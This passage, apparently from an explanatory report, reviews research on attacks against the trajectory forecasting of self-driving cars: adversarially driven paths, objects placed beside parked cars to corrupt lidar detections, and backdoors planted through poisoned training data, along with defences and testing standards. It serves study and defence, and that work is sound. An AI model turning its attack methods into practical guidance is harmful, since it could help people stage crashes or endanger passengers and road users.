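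More precise monitoring could reduce some of the uncertainty without prescribing a single standard driving test. The European Commission has proposed measurable criteria for which events must be reported, along with indicators that detect danger before a crash. Its researchers tested such indicators on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This indicator worked well on the crashes studied, but it would probably miss a robotaxi that brakes because it wrongly predicts another car will cut in, since the road ahead is clear and the danger is behind it.

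Countries can also add their own detail. China's representative said its national rules build on the draft GTR with more detailed provisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China published its mandatory standard for automated driving on 30 July 2026, and it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

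## Experiment: a nearby car driven so as to mislead the forecast

The rules and standards described so far mostly let each developer decide whether to look for ways of driving that mislead its forecasting model. Academic researchers have been looking for them since at least 2022. In their experiments, an attacker drives an ordinary car near a self-driving car, on a path that looks almost normal but makes the forecast badly wrong.

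Researchers used computers to find many paths for a nearby car that mislead the forecast, in recorded or simulated traffic. Later work showed that a real car could not have followed some of the early paths, and that restricting paths to realistic driving can make the forecast errors much smaller. None of the experiments tested a real self-driving car on a road.

### The 2022 experiment

Zhang and colleagues took recordings of ordinary traffic, chose one car in each scene and slightly altered its recent path. They gave the altered object history to a forecasting model and compared the forecast with where the car went next in the recording.

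A program searched for the alteration that made the forecast as wrong as possible. It could maximise the average displacement error (ADE), the final displacement error (FDE), or the average error in one direction: left, right, forwards or backwards. Direction matters because an attacker who wants to fake a lane change has to shift the forecast sideways, towards the self-driving car. With ŝ(t) as the forecast position and s(t) as the actual one, the error in a chosen direction is

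D = (1/F) × the sum of (ŝ(t) − s(t)) · r(t) over t = 1, …, F

where r(t) is an arrow of length 1 in that direction. If a forecast is 3 metres too far forward and 2 metres too far left, only the 2 metres count towards an attack to the left.

No position on the altered path could be more than 1 metre from the original, because a car 1.7 metres wide in the centre of a 3.7-metre lane has 1 metre to spare on each side. The car's speed, acceleration and rate of change of acceleration also had to stay within three standard deviations of their averages in the dataset. If an alteration broke either limit, the program shrank it until it met both.

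Zhang and colleagues tested three models (GRIP++, FQA and Trajectron++) on 100 scenes from each of three datasets. Apolloscape and nuScenes cover city streets, and NGSIM covers highways. On average, the attack raised ADE by 167% and FDE by 150%. In 62.2% of attacks, the average deviation was more than 1.85 metres, or half a lane width.

Half a lane is a sensible threshold for sideways errors because forecast errors tend to grow with time. If an error grows steadily over six time steps and averages half a lane, or 1.85 metres, it reaches about 3.2 metres at the last step, which puts the whole car in the next lane. But the 62.2% appears to include errors along the road, where half a lane has no special meaning, and a car at 50 km/h covers that distance in about an eighth of a second.

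That figure also describes attacks on a single forecast, which the self-driving car would soon replace with a new one. Misleading a series of forecasts is harder, because one path has to work for all of them. On Apolloscape, 53.6% of attacks on a single forecast passed the half-lane threshold, but only 22% did when the attacker had to mislead every forecast for three seconds. Tightening the limit on each position from 1 metre to 0.2 metres reduced the share for single forecasts to 27%.

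The most accurate model in normal traffic was not the most robust. On Apolloscape, the average displacement error of Trajectron++ rose from 1.31 metres normally to 7.11 metres under attack, while FQA's rose from 2.37 to 5.64 metres. FQA relies mainly on a car's last two positions, so changes to earlier ones have little effect. Choosing between these two models by their normal scores would therefore favour the one that did worse under attack. Map data, which an attacker cannot change by driving, lowered the error of Trajectron++ under attack from 8.73 to 6.81 metres on nuScenes.

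### From a wrong forecast to hard braking

In one case study, a car drove alongside the self-driving car and stayed in its own lane. Before the attack, the forecast was off sideways by 0.18 metres. Zhang and colleagues then altered the car's path by up to 0.5 metres over three seconds, which moved the forecast an average of 1.27 metres to the left. The forecast then crossed the self-driving car's path, as if the other car were changing lanes.

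The planning rules of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, would make the self-driving car try to stop before the crossing point. Stopping in time would require braking at 12 m/s², which is beyond Apollo's limit for normal driving and more than most cars can achieve. The team also reproduced the attack on Apollo 6.0 in a driving simulator, where the car braked hard.

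The average deviation in this case was well below half a lane. The error was dangerous because the two cars were side by side, so even a modest shift made their paths cross. The 62.2% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often an attack would cause hard braking.

In another case, the attacker varied a car's speed to make the model forecast that the car would slow down, and the planner slowed the self-driving car in response. The danger would depend on the distance between the cars.

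### Paths that a real car could follow

The limits in the first experiment were too loose. Also in 2022, Cao, Xiao and colleagues pointed out in *AdvDO* that the highest acceleration in nuScenes is over 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can manage. Errors in the recorded positions produce such values, so a limit based on the data can allow impossible driving. When the team repeated the earlier attack, 9% to 14% of its paths turned more sharply than a car can.

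Their own method altered the car's acceleration and steering instead of its positions. A simple model of vehicle motion then calculated the path, so a car could always drive it. They tested the method on Trajectron++ and a newer model, AgentFormer, using 150 nuScenes scenes.

The attack still worked when the nearby car was limited to realistic paths. The 2022 search method, which had relied partly on impossible paths, had little effect under this limit, raising AgentFormer's average displacement error from 1.83 to 1.88 metres. The new method found realistic paths that raised it to 3.39 metres.

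Cao and colleagues also tested how the errors affected two planners. One followed fixed rules, and the other calculated the path with the lowest penalty score. The table shows the results for 150 scenes.

| Planner | Collisions with one fixed plan | Collisions when replanning every 0.5 s | Left the road with one fixed plan | Left the road when replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 26 | 12 | None | None |
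| Cost-based | 10 | 7 | 43 | 23 |

Replanning prevented many of the failures, which is a good reason to test with a planner that can replan. The rule-based planner never left the road because it was designed to stay in the middle of the lane, but this also meant it couldn't steer to avoid a head-on collision. The simulation probably overstates the danger because the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, so a car behind the self-driving car could not brake when it stopped unexpectedly.

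### Counting only errors that are the model's fault

Both 2022 experiments altered a car's past motion but compared the forecast with the car's original future path, so a correct forecast can be scored as wrong. Suppose a driver plans to turn left, but the attack changes the car's approach so that it is going too fast to turn. A forecast that the car will go straight is then right, but it is scored as a large error because the car originally turned left.

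Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), at Delft University of Technology, fixed this by altering the past and future motion of the attacker's car together. The car had to remain able to complete its original manoeuvre and stay close to its original path. They used 1,024 left turns that 16 people had made in a driving simulator, across the path of an oncoming self-driving car. Trajectron++ used 1.2 seconds of past motion to forecast the next 1.2 seconds.

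The attack then became much weaker:

| Attack on Trajectron++ | ADE | Average acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| The 2022 method of Zhang and colleagues | 3.07 m | 49 m/s² |
| Altered acceleration and steering, past only | 1.03 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| The same, with limits on the future path | 0.25 m | 0.9 m/s² |

An average acceleration of 49 m/s², about five times that of gravity, is impossible for a road car. The shorter time between recorded positions probably explains much of the difference from nuScenes, where only about a tenth of such paths broke the turning limit. Moving one position sideways by 0.1 metres, with its neighbours unchanged, implies an acceleration of up to 2 × 0.1 / Δt², where Δt is the time between positions. That is 20 m/s² for the Delft data, with positions 0.1 seconds apart, but only 0.8 m/s² for nuScenes, with positions 0.5 seconds apart. Schumann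 and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator data also included crashes with extreme accelerations, which loosened the limits for the older method.

The realistic attack still doubled the error, but 0.25 metres would rarely change what a planner does. This is good evidence that the earlier experiments exaggerated the danger in this kind of scene. It is weaker evidence about other scenes, because it comes from one model, one manoeuvre and forecasts of 1.2 seconds, which give errors much less time to grow than 6-second forecasts do.

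The Delft team also tried an attack in which the attacker steers into the self-driving car's path while the model forecasts that they will miss each other, the opposite of making the car brake for nothing. About 72% of the realistic paths led to a collision, but only about 2% of the forecasts included one. ADE was about the same as usual, so a test based on displacement error would not have detected the attack.

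This result is alarming, but it partly reflects a limit of all forecasting. The largest change to the attacker's past path averaged less than 8 centimetres, so a person watching the car would have seen almost no sign that the driver was about to steer into a collision. The attacker also has to crash, which should deter most people. Even if no model could have forecast the attack, a planner could still reduce the harm by leaving more room.

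### An attacker who gets only yes or no

The first black-box attacks did not use the model's internals, but the attacker could still measure exactly how wrong each forecast was. In *DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the attacker learns only whether a path misled the model enough. The program starts with a path that does and gradually moves it back towards the normal one, keeping only changes that still mislead the model enough.

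An attack counted as successful if the path met limits on vehicle motion and the forecast moved by more than 2 metres sideways, or 3 metres for attacks along the road. The attacks succeeded in 41% to 81% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. The lowest rate was for Trajectron++ with a map. Without a map, its rate on the same data was 78%. Separate attacks on accuracy raised ADE to between 1.9 and 4.2 times its normal value.

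This attacker needs less information, but still more than a driver would normally have. The program calculated each answer by comparing the model's forecast with the car's actual path. On the road, an attacker would see only whether the self-driving car braked or swerved, which it might do for another reason. The program could also make 1,000 attempts in the same scene, which no driver could do in traffic. Li and colleagues altered only the past path, so the Delft criticism applies to their results too.

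All four experiments tested Trajectron++, which allows a rough comparison:

| Experiment | Data | Forecast length | Normal ADE | ADE under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Apolloscape, no map | 3 s | 1.31 m | 7.11 m |
| Zhang and colleagues | nuScenes, with map | 6 s | 2.69 m | 6.81 m |
| Cao and colleagues | nuScenes, with map | 6 s | 1.88 m | 3.20 m |
| Schumann and colleagues | Simulated left turns | 1.2 s | 0.12 m | 0.25 m |
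| Li and colleagues | Apolloscape, no map | 3 s | 1.00 m | 4.23 m |
| Li and colleagues | nuScenes, with map | 6 s | 1.99 m | 4.05 m |

### Defences and what they cost

Because the altered paths in the 2022 experiment often had jerky acceleration, engineers can defend against them by adding random disturbances to the training data, so that the model learns to cope with them, or by smoothing each path before the model uses it. Zhang and colleagues combined the two defences during training and reduced the error under attack by 26%, or 28% according to their introduction, but the error in normal traffic rose by 11%. In the fake lane change, adding disturbances to the training data reduced the braking required from 12 to 6 m/s². The test was fair because the attacker knew about the defence and could adapt to it.

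Smoothing paths without retraining the model was a worse trade-off. It reduced the error under attack by 13% but raised the normal error by 28%. Smoothing only suspicious paths raised the normal error by just 6% and reduced the error under attack by 12%. But the detector used to find those paths flagged 27% of normal paths as well as 88% of attacks. If one car in 10,000 were attacking, it would flag about 2,700 innocent cars for every attacker. That many false alarms may be acceptable if the only response is a little smoothing, but not if the car brakes or reports the driver.

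Engineers can also train a model on the attacks. Cao and colleagues report that this improved robustness by 54%, but only when the attacks were realistic. Training on the older, partly impossible paths made the model much worse, even in normal traffic.

A newer defence, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to a car's history several times, makes a forecast from each noisy copy and averages the results:

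g(x) = (1/N) × the sum of f(x + εᵢ) over i = 1, …, N

Here x is the history, f is the original model and εᵢ is the noise in copy i. A path chosen to mislead the model may work only if its positions are almost exactly right, and the noise shifts them. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, used 20 copies and the realistic attack from Delft.

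The benefit of adding noise varied widely. On recordings of German roundabouts, a small attack raised the ADE of Trajectron++ from 0.12 to 4.99 metres. Retraining the model with noise in the acceleration and steering cut the error under attack to 0.49 metres but raised the normal error to 0.38 metres. For the simulated left turns, the most consistent setting reduced the error under attack only from 0.66 to 0.64 metres. With too much noise and no retraining, the error under attack on roundabouts more than doubled, to 10.6 metres.

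The roundabout result also shows that a realistic attack can still cause a very large error. The small errors in the earlier Delft experiment may therefore be due more to the left turns tested than to any general property of Trajectron++.

Whether the defence is worth using depends on how common attacks are. In the roundabout example, smoothing adds 0.26 metres of error to a normal forecast and removes 4.50 metres from one under attack. It therefore reduces the average error only if more than 0.26 / (0.26 + 4.50), or about 5.5%, of forecasts are under attack. Real attacks would surely be far rarer. But average error is a poor measure of danger, so the developer would need to compare how the car drives with and without the defence.

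### What a guarantee covers

Defences that work against known attacks can fail against better ones. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, note that this has already happened to forecasting models that researchers had considered robust. They used randomized smoothing to calculate a guarantee for forecasts of pedestrians: if the total change to the past path is no more than R, the smoothed forecast remains within a chosen distance of the truth. The formula is

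R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the amount of noise and p is a cautious estimate of how often the noisy forecasts are close enough. Φ⁻¹ converts that probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, if σ is 0.4 metres and p is 99%, R is 0.4 × 2.33, or about 0.93 metres.

R covers all the past positions together, so an attacker who shifts eight positions by the same distance can move each by only 0.93 / √8, or about 0.33 metres, within the guarantee. Moving every position by a full metre, as the 2022 limits permitted, would be far outside it.

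More noise can extend the guarantee but make the forecasts worse. In *TrajRS*, the largest amount of noise raised one model's normal error from 0.21 to 0.59 metres but lowered another's from 0.29 to 0.26. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024) describes the extreme case, where unlimited noise always produces the same forecast, which is perfectly stable but useless.

A developer could use the guarantee to compare models on recorded scenes, but it would not show whether a car in traffic should rely on a forecast. Calculating it required 10,000 noisy copies of each scene and a recording of where the pedestrian went next. In the main tests, only the best of 20 forecast paths had to be close to the pedestrian's actual path, so a planner could still use one of the other 19.

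### Large errors without an attacker

Forecasting models can also react badly to changes that nobody designed to mislead them. *CausalAgents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022), a study from Google and Waymo, removed road users that should not have mattered from recorded scenes. Five people reviewed each scene and marked every road user who might have influenced the recording car's driver. Only those marked by at least one reviewer stayed in the scene, on average 13% of all road users.

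The team then removed all the irrelevant road users and forecast the recording car's path again with MultiPath++, SceneTransformer and Wayformer, which performed better than older models on standard benchmarks. In a typical scene the forecast hardly changed, but in some the error changed by more than a metre, and occasionally by up to 8 metres. In one example, the car turned right, but the model no longer included a right turn among its forecasts after the removal.

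Most of this did not show up in the average error. For MultiPath++, the average rose only 5%, from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, because the forecasts improved in many scenes and got worse in others. The average absolute change in error per scene was 0.141 metres, or 37.5% of the original error. Across all the models, this percentage ranged from 25% to 38%.

One possible reason is that the models used parked cars to infer where the road went, although they had a map. Another is that nearly empty scenes were rare in training. Removing fewer of the irrelevant road users had much less effect, which fits the second explanation. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) also points out that reviewers judged road users one at a time, but the test removed them in groups. If two parked vans block the same lane, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both opens the lane. Some of the changes in the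 forecasts may therefore have been reasonable.

This weakness was easier to reduce than the effects of an attack. When Roelofs and colleagues randomly removed stationary road users during training, one version of MultiPath++ became less sensitive, and its normal error fell from 0.900 to 0.819 metres. They still concluded that learned forecasting models may not be reliable enough on their own and that developers should combine them with other methods.

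### Whether a driver could do this on the road

The attacker's most serious practical obstacle is finding a path that works on a particular company's model. In the 2022 experiment, black-box attacks did about as well as those that used the model's internals, but in both cases the researchers could run the model as often as they liked. An attacker without that access could design a path on a public model and hope that it also misleads the real one. About 90% of paths transferred this way increased the error. But when Zhang and colleagues transferred paths to Trajectron++, the errors were only about 16% as large as on the model the paths were designed for.

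The attacker also has to drive accurately. Some of the paths differ from normal driving by only a few tens of centimetres, so software would probably have to steer the car. Errors in the attacker's driving and in the self-driving car's measurements would both alter the path. The smoothing results give mixed evidence about how much these errors would matter. Adding position noise of about 0.25 metres and averaging the forecasts, without retraining, reduced the forecast error on roundabouts from 4.99 to 1.41 metres but barely changed it on left turns.

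A production system may be more robust than these research models because it can use longer histories, better maps and separate safety checks. Trajectron++, which even the 2026 attack used, dates from 2020. But Waymo researchers helped to run the *CausalAgents* study, and the stronger models in that study still made occasional large errors. Production models probably have some weaknesses of this kind, but the experiments don't show how large they are or whether a driver could exploit them.

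Someone can make a robotaxi brake just by cutting in front of it. A driver who follows a misleading path instead never leaves their own lane and can plausibly deny doing anything wrong. That might appeal to someone staging crashes for insurance money, but probably not to an ordinary prankster.

### Which existing check would find the weakness

Waymo's collision avoidance tests would probably miss a fake lane change, as they would miss the weaving driver. Tests under UN Regulation 185 or ISO 21448 could include a misleading manoeuvre once someone had found one.

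Robustness testing under ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest to covering this attack because it can include errors in a car's recorded positions, but random errors would be a poor substitute for an attack. If one in a million permitted changes misleads the model, 10,000 random trials have only a 1% chance of finding one. A program that searches for the worst change has a much better chance, and Li and colleagues often succeeded within 1,000 attempts.

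Wallace Ruiz's extension of the SESIP certification scheme would require this kind of search at its higher levels, but it is still only a proposal. A developer could already run such a test on its own model, which it can query without limit. The test should use paths that a car can drive, limit the future part of each path as well as the past, and let the planner respond to each new forecast. The pass mark could then be based on how the self-driving car drives. For example, it must not brake harder than 4 m/s² for a vehicle that stays in its own lane, even after 1,000 attempts to make it do so.

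## Experiment: objects beside a parked car that mislead the forecast

An attacker who misleads a forecast by driving has to follow a calculated path very accurately. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) instead placed ordinary objects near a parked car. The objects caused small errors in a lidar detector's estimate of the car's position and heading. The forecasting model then predicted that the parked car would pull out, and the planner changed the self-driving car's path to avoid it.

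The attack worked on recorded traffic and on data from a real test car, but only against research software that relied on lidar. Nobody has published a test of it on a production robotaxi. Tests of other attacks on commercial cars suggest that many attacks that work in the laboratory fail against production systems, although a few work every time.

### How a small detection error becomes a wrong forecast

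A lidar detector estimates a vehicle's position, size and heading from the shape of the points its laser pulses return. Objects close to a parked car add points, which can distort that shape. In the tests by Lou and colleagues, most of the resulting position errors were under a metre. Some heading errors were large, and the detector sometimes estimated that the car was facing backwards.

The tracker then adds the false position and heading to the object history. Suppose the detector measures a parked car correctly several times, half a second apart, and then places it half a metre too close to the road. In the history, the car now appears to have just started moving at 1 m/s. If the forecasting model extends that movement for 3 seconds, it puts the car 3 metres into the road. A heading error can have the same effect, because a car moving at 2 m/s and pointing 30 degrees towards the road also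 travels 3 metres sideways in 3 seconds.

Altering the newest state in a parked car's recorded history misleads the forecast most. Lou and colleagues altered each of the five states in turn and measured how close the forecast path came to the self-driving car's planned path. Without an attack, the average distance was 6.3 metres. For Trajectron++, altering the oldest state reduced it only to 6.1 metres, but altering the newest reduced it to 2.7. AgentFormer was less sensitive to the newest state, with distances of 5.9 metres for the oldest and 3.9 for the newest. Trajectron++ processes the states in order and depends heavily on the last one, while AgentFormer measures all positions relative to the current one, so an error in the current position affects all the others.

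Most forecast errors of this kind are harmless. In an early trial, randomly placed objects made the model forecast that the parked car would move, but in a direction that kept it clear of the self-driving car. Lou and colleagues therefore ignored displacement error and searched for placements that made the model forecast the parked car reaching a point on the self-driving car's planned path at the same time as the self-driving car. A placement that caused a sudden brake at one speed did nothing when the self-driving car approached faster, so the final method looked for placements that worked over a range of speeds.

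### The test on recorded traffic

Lou and colleagues chose 100 nuScenes scenes in which the recording car approached a parked vehicle. They added simulated lidar points for the objects and ran the data through detection, tracking, forecasting and planning software. They also varied the car's speed from 0.5 to 1.5 times the recorded speed.

Their main measure was the "collision rate":

collision rate = forecasts in which the parked car's path hits the planned path / all forecasts

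A hit means that the outlines of the two vehicles are predicted to overlap at some future time step. No vehicles collide, in reality or in the simulation, and the planner may well avoid the predicted crash. The hit rate measures how often the attack gives the planner a reason to react.

The rate reached 63% when the attacker could run 2,000 trials on a copy of the driving software, and was about 40% with 100 trials. The comparison method was a brute-force search that tried many random placements and kept the best. Even with 2,000 trials, it did worse than the new method with 400.

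With 100 trials, the attack also changed more than half of the self-driving car's planned paths enough for Lou and colleagues to class them as a sudden brake, a sudden acceleration or a lane change. These labels can overstate the change. A plan counted as a sudden brake if it fell more than 2 metres short of the original. Steady braking at about 0.44 m/s² for 3 seconds is enough to do that, and passengers would barely notice it. Some of the plans surely involved much harder braking, but the label does not show how many.

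### The test with a real car

For the physical test, Lou and colleagues drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar past a parked Tesla Model 3 that had pieces of cardboard near it. They fed the recordings to the driving software afterwards, so the test shows what the planner would have decided, but the car never acted on the false forecast.

A run counted as a success if the attack moved the planned path by more than 1 metre on average. The attack succeeded in 18 of 20 runs, with the Tesla on either side of the road and the test car travelling at about 5 or 10 km/h. Brute-force placements succeeded in 6 of 10 runs and random placements in 0 of 10.

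The attack succeeded in 18 of 20 runs, which is good evidence that it works on real lidar data in this setting. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would be 68% to 99%. But they all used the same parked car, the same lidar and very few placements, so they are much weaker evidence about other streets and sensors. Random objects had no successes in 10 runs, which is mildly reassuring about ordinary clutter but rules out only success rates above about 26%.

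The speeds were also very low. A car at 10 km/h braking at 7 m/s² stops in about half a metre, and a needless stop at that speed is unlikely to hurt anyone. The nuScenes test covered ordinary traffic speeds but used simulated objects, so neither test combined real objects with a car at normal speed.

Small changes in position made the attack less reliable. It succeeded in 3 of 5 runs when the team moved each object by 10 centimetres, and in 1 of 5 when they moved each by 30 centimetres. When the test car drove a metre to the left or right of the expected line, the attack succeeded in 5 of 10 runs. A robotaxi would not always pass a parked car on the same line, so many attempts would fail. The attack also faded once the test car had passed the point the attacker had planned for, because the false measurement was no longer the latest one. A car that had started to brake might then carry on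 normally.

### Checking whether the movement is possible

A parked car cannot turn round in half a second, and software can check for that. Lou and colleagues tested a rule based on the largest change of heading that a car could make between two measurements:

Δh = v × Δt × tan(θ) / L

Here v is the car's measured speed, Δt the time between measurements, θ the largest steering angle and L the distance between the axles. With θ set to 1 radian (57 degrees) and L to 2.5 metres, a car moving at 1 m/s could turn by at most 0.31 radians (18 degrees) in half a second. If the heading changed by more than the limit at least twice, the software replaced the suspect measurements with estimates based on earlier ones.

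The rule caught 178 of 400 attacks and reduced the collision rate from 40% to 25%. It might have caught more with a stricter limit, since it allowed a steering angle of 57 degrees, which few cars can reach. With a limit of 35 degrees, the same car could turn by only 8 degrees in half a second. But a stricter limit would also flag more ordinary measurement errors, and Lou and colleagues did not report how often the 57-degree limit flagged them.

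PercepGuard, an existing detector of attacks on perception, caught only 4 of the 400. It looks for objects whose movement does not match their type, but a car that appears to pull out is moving like a car. The 2025 study *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* notes more generally that errors caused by objects can persist and look plausible to later software, which makes them hard to tell from normal sensor noise.

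### A version that lasts longer

Yu, Han and colleagues (*Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving*, 2025) tried to design an attack that does not depend on a single moment. Their method searches for object placements that distort several successive measurements. They compared it with the method of Lou and colleagues on 50 nuScenes scenes, using the same driving software. The table gives the collision rates.

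| Method | At the planned moment | Average over four successive forecasts | At the planned moment, with an unfamiliar forecasting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 27% | Not given | 14% |
| Lou and colleagues, rerun by Yu and colleagues | 42% | 26% | 28% |
| Yu and colleagues | 64% | 53% | 26% |

The average over four forecasts is the most important result, because a planner that ignores one strange forecast may still react to several in a row. The new method also worked better when the self-driving car was up to a metre from the expected point.

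The exact collision rates are uncertain. When Yu and colleagues increased the search effort in four steps, the rate went from 50% to 64%, then fell to 44% and rose to 68%. A more thorough search should not make an attack weaker, so chance probably accounts for much of that variation. Their rerun of the older attack may have understated what that method can do. In the rerun, the attack lost its effect when the car was 10 centimetres from the expected point, whereas in the road test by Lou and colleagues it still worked half the time at one metre. Yu and colleagues reported no test with a real car.

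### What happened when researchers tested commercial cars

The best evidence on whether laboratory attacks also work on production cars comes from a different task, reading traffic signs. In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported that altered signs could consistently mislead a commercial car. Later papers often tested only one car model or none.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested three published attacks on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. The researchers put printed patches on stop and speed limit signs to hide the signs from the cars' cameras. They designed the patches using public sign-recognition models because the manufacturers keep theirs secret. They tried 30 combinations of car, sign and patch, three times each.

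The patch never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. Its overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when attacks made for one research model were used on another. The overall rate understates the risk for one car, which missed the stop sign every time in the other two combinations.

Part of the explanation lies in how the cars use their detections. Three of the four models remembered a sign until they had driven past it, even if it had been out of sight for a minute. A patch that hides a sign must therefore work at every moment when the car might detect it, while a fake sign has to work only once. If an attack has probability q of working at each of n independent moments, then

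chance of hiding a real sign = qⁿ

chance of showing a fake one = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.5 and n = 5, the chances are 3% and 97%.

An attack using objects beside a parked car has to work only once if the planner brakes hard at the first forecast of a conflict, but five times in a row if the planner waits for five such forecasts, although successive errors are unlikely to be independent. Waiting also delays braking when the parked car really is pulling out, and at 50 km/h a self-driving car covers 7 metres in half a second. Uber's test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had a one-second delay before emergency braking, meant to avoid reacting to false alarms. A planner could slow down gently at the first alarming forecast and brake hard only if the next ones show the same conflict.

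The sign study is fairly good evidence that an attack's success against a research model does not predict its success against a product. It is much weaker evidence about robotaxis, because the cars had driver-assistance systems, which use fewer sensors, and the researchers tested them at 5 mph on the roof of a car park.

### Several sensors, ordinary safeguards and secret models

A 2022 survey, *SoK*, found that researchers rarely tested attacks on a complete driving system. A survey by Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), with the same short title, reviewed 121 papers on attacks and defences. Its first author, Qingzhao Zhang, also led the 2022 experiment in which a nearby car misled the forecast by the way it drove.

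The most obvious gap is that Lou and colleagues did not test a system that combines several kinds of sensor. Of 59 attacks on detection or on a vehicle's estimate of its own position, researchers had tested only 4 against such a system. Cardboard that distorts the lidar's view of a parked car may have no effect on a camera image, and radar can measure directly that the car is not moving. Waymo's cars carry all three sensors, so the attack would probably be harder against them.

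Extra sensors would not necessarily prevent the attack. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe an attack that alters only the lidar data, in a region where lidar dominates the combined result. According to UC Irvine, researchers there designed a single printed object that both the camera and lidar models of industry-grade driving systems failed to detect. Extra sensors help only if the software detects when they disagree and responds sensibly. If it averages a correct position with one that is 0.8 metres off, the error is still 0.4 metres.

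Ordinary engineering can also block an attack it wasn't designed to stop. Baidu's Apollo software smooths object histories before it makes a forecast and may make no forecast for an object below a speed threshold. Zhang, Luo and colleagues conclude that Apollo would forecast no movement for the parked car. This is a strong objection to the experiment, because Lou and colleagues connected separate research models without such a filter. Still, the false measurements make the car appear to move, and a large enough jump might exceed the threshold. Someone would have to run the attack on Apollo to find out.

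Because the filter ignores slow movement, the software will also take longer to detect a parked car that is starting to pull out.

The survey leaves out end-to-end systems such as Tesla's. A network with no explicit object history might avoid this chain of errors, or it might make a similar mistake that is harder to trace.

Keeping the software secret gives some protection. Lou and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the detection, tracking and forecasting models. When they designed the attack on Trajectron++ and used it on AgentFormer, the collision rate was at most 31%. In a similar test, the collision rate for the longer-lasting attack fell from 64% to 26%. Both tests changed only the forecasting model. An attacker outside a robotaxi company normally wouldn't know any of the software, so the rate would probably be even lower.

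But a company should not rely on secrecy alone. An employee can leak a model, and researchers can take apart a car they own. An attacker can also watch how robotaxis react as they pass a parked car, which is easier than repeating a precise manoeuvre in moving traffic. The two successful patches in the sign study worked on a car whose software the researchers had never seen.

### Tricks that people have played on robotaxis

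There appears to be no documented case of anyone deliberately deceiving a deployed robotaxi's forecast. The known tricks work in simpler ways.

The OECD incident record *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) describes a man who made Waymo cars stop by wearing a shirt with a stop sign on it. Some viewers suggested the cars had stopped because he was standing in the road. He then tried again from the footpath, and CarExpert reports that the cars stopped in three of four tests. The shirt caused an error in the software that reads signs, but the forecast of his movement may have been correct.

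Other people have simply obstructed the cars. Fortune (2023) reported on San Francisco activists who put traffic cones on the hoods of robotaxis. One organiser told NPR, in a story carried by KQED, that a cone was enough to disable a car. The AI Incident Database lists a report of someone blocking a Waymo car's sensors while two passengers were inside.

These cases show that some people will interfere with robotaxis for fun or as a protest, but few would bother with a forecasting attack because a cone is cheaper and always works. Such an attack might never appear in the records. The robotaxi would brake for no visible reason beside a parked car with some rubbish near it. Unless another vehicle hit the robotaxi, the company would not have to report the event to NHTSA, and its own engineers might attribute the braking to sensor noise.

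### Which test would reveal the weakness

Most of the existing checks would probably miss this attack. Waymo's collision avoidance tests begin when another road user does something surprising, but in this attack the other car stays parked. An assessor under UN Regulation 185 could place objects beside a parked car on a test track, but random placements did not mislead the forecast in any of the 10 runs with the real car. Under Regulation 155, whether the attack was tested would depend on how the manufacturer had rated the risk.

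Developers are most likely to discover the problem in the analysis of dependencies under ISO 21448, because that analysis should cover how detection errors affect the forecast. The robustness tests in ISO/PAS 8800 could then measure the effect. A developer would record how large the errors are in its own detector's estimates of parked cars, search within those limits for the errors that most shift the forecast into the self-driving car's path, and run the complete software on them with all the sensors simulated. It would then repeat the worst cases on a test track with real objects and a car at normal speed.

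A company can also look for the weakness by comparing forecasts with outcomes in its ordinary driving records. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week and passes ten parked cars per mile would provide 20 million of these comparisons each week. Engineers should examine every parked car that the model wrongly predicted would move, including those whose forecast paths led away from the robotaxi, because these harmless errors are far more common and come from the same fault. Neither standard specifically requires this search, and no approval authority has to ask for its results.

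## Experiments: corrupted training data and maps

An attacker who can alter a forecasting model's training data can create a weakness in the model instead of having to search for one. Researchers have planted backdoors by changing as little as 5% of the data. Some of the resulting models forecast ordinary traffic almost as well as before but made badly wrong forecasts when a nearby car made a movement chosen in advance. Other researchers altered the map that the model uses on the road instead of the training data.

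In all these experiments, the attacker had access that an outsider would find hard to get. Their relevance to a production robotaxi therefore depends on who handles the vehicle's data and how closely anyone checks that data.

### A movement instead of a sticker

An attacker might plant a backdoor in an image classifier by adding a small sticker to some training pictures of stop signs and labeling those pictures as speed limit signs. The model learns to associate the sticker with the speed limit label. Anyone can then cause the error by putting the same sticker on a real stop sign.

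In a forecasting model, the trigger is a pattern of movement and the output is a predicted path. The attacker might add a braking car to some training examples and replace another vehicle's recorded future path with a false one. Someone later has to perform the trigger on the road, so it must be physically possible and reasonably safe to drive. It should also be rare, or ordinary drivers will perform it by accident.

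An attack's success is harder to define for a forecasting model than for a classifier, whose labels are either right or wrong. A predicted path can be off by 20 centimetres or 5 metres, so researchers have to decide how large an error counts as a success.

### A car that brakes behind another

In *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (2023), Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues used the nuScenes dataset to plant backdoors in AutoBot, a published forecasting model. They trained it to forecast that a vehicle would brake, or curve to the right, whenever a trigger was present.

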